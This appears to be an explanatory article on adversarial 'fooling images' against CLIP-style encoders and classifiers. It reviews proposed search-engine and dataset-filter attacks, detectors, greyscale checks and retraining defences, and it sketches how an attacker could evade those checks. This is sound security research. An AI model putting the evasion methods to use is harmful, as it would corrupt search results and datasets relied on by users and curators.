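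To look for such evidence, researchers could adapt the mislabelling experiment by training a new network on SPOOK images, each labelled with its target, and testing it on photographs. Making 100 training images per label would take about 236 hours on the graphics processor that Gupta and colleagues used. If the network classified clearly more than 0.1% of photographs correctly, the dots would have to share something with real pictures of their targets. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have memorised where the dots lie, which would not help it classify photographs.

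## Detecting fooling images and retraining against them

Fooling images matter most where a program acts on the CLIP score without anyone checking the image. Search engines can rank images by this score, dataset builders filter by it, and other systems use embeddings to index images or remove duplicates. Gupta and colleagues point out that many such systems rely on one fixed encoder. SPOOK images rarely work on a second model, but they only need to fool the encoder in use.

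Dataset filters show how directly the score can decide. On OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, a filter with a cut-off of 0.3 for ImageNet labels would keep a typical page of SPOOK dots, at 0.33, and discard a typical photograph, at 0.27. (Photographs score higher with fuller descriptions.)

### Proposed attacks and demonstrations

Besides censorship and advertising, Freiberger and colleagues describe how a vandal could add many unrecognisable master images to a search engine so that a wide range of searches returns nonsense.

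An attacker would need only ten master images to fill the first ten places for 25 search terms, compared with 250 images if each targeted one term. The attacker may not need access to the database, since a crawler might collect the images from a website or a web form might accept them. Even a human reviewer could miss an altered photograph, especially if the attacker picks an original whose texture hides the pattern.

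Nguyen and colleagues raised similar concerns about image classifiers. They imagined someone showing a security camera a patch of noise that it classifies as a face, without alarming people nearby. They also suggested that a background pattern on a web page could mislead a search engine about the page's topic without visitors noticing the pattern.

These are scenarios researchers have proposed, not reports of real attacks. The closest thing to a field test comes from Zhang, Suya and colleagues, who also tried their method on an image-to-image search system from Pinecone, a widely used embedding database.

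### A network that detects altered pictures

One defence is to screen images before the CLIP-style model scores them. Freiberger and colleagues built a detector from VGG19, a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained it on 60,000 images, half of them ordinary photographs and half the same photographs after projected gradient descent had turned them into master images for 25 labels. After one pass through these images, the detector correctly classified 99.01% of 10,000 test images.

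That leaves 99 mistakes, an error rate that may be too high for a large database. Suppose the detector is wrong equally often on photographs and fooling images, and a database contains a million photographs and 100 fooling images. It would flag about 9,900 photographs and 99 fooling images, so only 1% of the flagged images would be fooling images. Freiberger and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, and a stricter threshold might give far fewer false alarms but miss more fooling images.

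The test also covered a narrow range of images. Every master image came from the same search method and targeted the same model, a ViT-B/32. To save computing time, each search ran for 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000. The result shows that a network can easily recognise the faint pattern this method produces, but not whether the detector would flag a white page with coloured dots, the grainy output of latent variable evolution, or an altered picture from a search designed to avoid detection.

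### Scoring the picture again in grey

Chen and colleagues propose a check based on greyscale conversion, which needs no extra network. Their optimised images lost an average of 63.2% of their CLIP score when converted to greyscale, while the original images lost only 8.5%. On those averages, a photograph that scores 0.27 drops to about 0.25, and an optimised image that scores 0.66 drops to about 0.24.

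The check measures the average change over the N target labels:

D(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ |s(x, cᵢ) − s(grey(x), cᵢ)|

It flags an image if D(x) exceeds one threshold and D(x) divided by the original score exceeds another. The second condition adjusts for the original score, since a high score can fall further than a low one.

Chen and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies heavily on colour, but a simpler explanation is that greyscale conversion damages any pattern that treats the three colour channels separately. The conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average. If the best changes to the three channels are unrelated, the averaged pattern keeps only a third of its effect on the score, by a first-order estimate.

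The check's best reported score was 91%, but the paper calls this figure accuracy in its summary and precision in its results. Accuracy is the share of all images that the check sorts correctly, while precision is the share of flagged images that are fakes. Chen and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on the images they used for evaluation, which tends to make a detector look better than it is.

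The altered pictures in this test were also unusual because each one targeted its own category. A photograph of a goldfish, for example, would become a picture that scores even higher as a goldfish. People can still see what the label describes in such a picture, so the result may not carry over to pictures that target something else. The formula also needs the target labels, and a defender doesn't know which ones an attacker chose. A search engine could get around this by using each query as the label and rescoring only its top results in greyscale.

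Chen and colleagues argue that the check is hard to evade because an attacker has to keep the score high while keeping both measures of colour dependence low. They didn't test this against an attacker who knows about the check, and they doubt that it works for every method.

An attacker could evade the check by making the fooling image grey from the start. Greyscale conversion then changes nothing, so D(x) is zero whatever the score. The search would have one value per pixel to adjust instead of three. If the derivatives for the three channels are unrelated and similar in size, the first-order gain for the same limit on each value is still about 58% of the gain in colour, and a somewhat looser limit could make up much of the difference. The check's value against a determined attacker depends on whether real searches in grey reach high enough scores, which is easy to test.

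### A label for images that show nothing

A model can also be trained to label fooling images as a separate category. Freiberger and colleagues tried this on a ViT-L/14 model by adding an "off-manifold" token as a label. They fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and added two images with this label to every batch of 20, one of random noise and one from latent variable evolution. After each training step, they ran the evolutionary search for one more iteration so that the fooling image kept adapting to the changing model.

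Retraining with the new label worked on the images that Freiberger and colleagues already had. Random noise and the original master image now scored well below the average for ImageNet photographs. But when they ran a new search from scratch on the retrained model, the resulting image scored about as high as photographs on all the targeted labels.

One possible reason is that the fooling images used in training varied too little. Each iteration of the search continued from the best previous solution, so the model was trained on one slowly changing image. A new search starts from a different point and can find a kind of image that the model never learned to reject. The experiment used a very low learning rate and one pass through ImageNet, so longer or more varied training might work better.

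### Why retraining worked on ImageNet but not on digits

Nguyen and colleagues had tried a similar approach on classifiers, with mixed results. They evolved CPPN patterns to fool a network, added them to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network and ran evolution again.

For handwritten digits, they repeated this until they had 15 networks. The extra class started with 6,000 images and grew by 1,000 each round, until it made up about a quarter of the training data. Evolved images still fooled the last network with a median confidence of 99.15%, compared with 99.99% for the first. The median had fallen to 73% and 76% in two earlier rounds, but it rose again each time.

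On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues added a new class of 9,000 patterns, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class, and trained a new AlexNet. After this single round, the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling without the extra images in the new class.

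Nguyen et al. suspect that a network can tell CPPN patterns from photographs more easily than from simple digits. To test what the retrained AlexNet had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable CPPN images from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the class for fooling images, so it had learned to recognise the general style of CPPN images, whether or not they showed anything. This explains why evolution with the same encoding had so much trouble fooling it, but it also means that the network rejected pictures people could recognise. The experiment doesn't show whether static or dots would have fooled it.

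### Retraining only the last layer

In *SPOOF*, Gupta and colleagues repeated the idea with three encodings and three classifiers. They added 10,000 fooling images to the training data as a 1,001st class and retrained only the final layer of each network. The table gives the median confidence that new searches reached before and after retraining.

| Classifier | Patterns | Static | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
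| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining slowed the search for fooling images but did not stop it. Only the search for static on ResNet-50 largely failed, succeeding for 35% of the classes, down from 96%. The search for dots reached a higher median confidence on all three retrained networks than on the originals, but Gupta and colleagues allowed it 150,000 queries per class instead of 50,000 because the confidence was still rising at the original limit.

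For patterns on AlexNet, Gupta and colleagues saw a drop of 7 percentage points, while Nguyen and colleagues saw a drop of 76. Both groups used CPPNs and about the same number of fooling images. The most obvious difference is that Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network, which took about ten days, while Gupta and colleagues trained only the final layer.

That final layer can only reweight the features that the earlier layers compute. If a fooling image produces the same features as a photograph of a maze, no choice of weights can separate the two. Retraining the earlier layers could, in principle, make the network compute features that differ between them. The two experiments also differ in other details, so settling this would require directly comparing full and partial retraining on the same fooling images.

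### Testing a defence with new searches

A fooling image is found by searching against one particular system. Any change to the system can break the image without making the next search harder, so a defence has to be tested on images mined after it is in place. The off-manifold token worked against old images but failed against new ones. Shifting the centroids of the image and text embeddings also looked much weaker against new images, although it still reduced their success.

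For a detector, the new search must also try to avoid detection. If d(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that image x is a fooling image, an attacker can maximise

s(x, c) − γ d(x)

where γ sets how much weight to give to evasion. With access to both networks, the attacker can compute the gradient of this whole expression as easily as that of the score. Without access, a black-box search can reject every candidate that the detector flags, provided the service reveals which ones those are. Neither Freiberger and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran such a search, so their detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

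A new search may fail because of its own limits rather than because the defence works. The retrained classifiers in *SPOOF* would have looked more resistant if the search had stopped at 50,000 queries instead of 150,000. A convincing test would therefore use several search methods, including gradient-based ones, and give each at least as many steps as it needed to fool the unprotected model. Training for robust encoders runs new searches throughout, but only among images close to real photographs.

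### Asking a second encoder

Gupta and colleagues suggest checking whether several encoders agree before trusting a match. When they scored SPOOK images made for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 on other models, the intended label was among the top five for only 3.9% of them on ViT-B/32 and 2.1% on DINOv3. A search engine that required a top-five rank from a second encoder would therefore have rejected at least 96% of these images. It would also reject some genuine photographs, but the researchers didn't measure how many.

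An attacker who knows about the second encoder can target both. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they evolved images to fool three classifiers at once. They succeeded for almost a quarter of the classes, though all three classifiers had learned from the same photographs. Combining encoders trained on different data might work better, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested agreement between encoders as a defence.

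They also propose detecting sparse dots directly and comparing the image with a captioning model's output. A caption such as "coloured dots on a white background" would contradict a high score for "spaniel". These are only proposals so far. A captioning model that uses the same image encoder might make the same mistake, so one with an independent encoder would be better.

Search engines can also look for fooling images by counting how often each image ranks first. In tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, the most successful unaltered picture ranked first for only 102 of 25,000 captions, so an image that ranks first for thousands of unrelated searches would stand out. They also tested existing techniques for dealing with items that naturally match too many queries, but these failed against pictures that targeted only one concept, probably because such pictures don't rank first for an unusual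 range of searches. A SPOOK image for a single label would be just as hard to spot this way.

### Compressing or cropping every image

Compressing, cropping or blurring a finished SPOOK image removes most of its gains. Gupta and colleagues found that, with Flickr30k captions, cropping to the central 90% reduced the share of images whose target ranked first from 82.8% to zero, and JPEG compression reduced it to 3.1%. They present these results as a measure of fragility, not as a test of a defence.

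If a service compresses every image before scoring it, a black-box search accounts for the compression because it receives scores for the compressed images. The search may still become harder, because JPEG rounding could erase the effect of changing a single colour value, and SPOOK would then reject the change.

Random alterations should hinder an attacker more. Suppose a service crops each image differently every time, so that repeated scores for the same image have a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical accepted dot raises the score by about 0.00035. An attacker would have to score the image about 1,600 times with the dot and 1,600 times without it to reduce the random error in the comparison to that size. Testing 50,000 proposals would therefore take at least 80 million queries for one label.

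An attacker with the model's weights can do better, because a gradient search can average over many random views at every step. But when researchers used such searches to visualise what a model had learned, the images tended to show recognisable features of the label. Random views might therefore force an attacker to depict the label, at least in part. To test this, researchers would have to run gradient searches against the randomised service and show the resulting images to people who don't know the labels.
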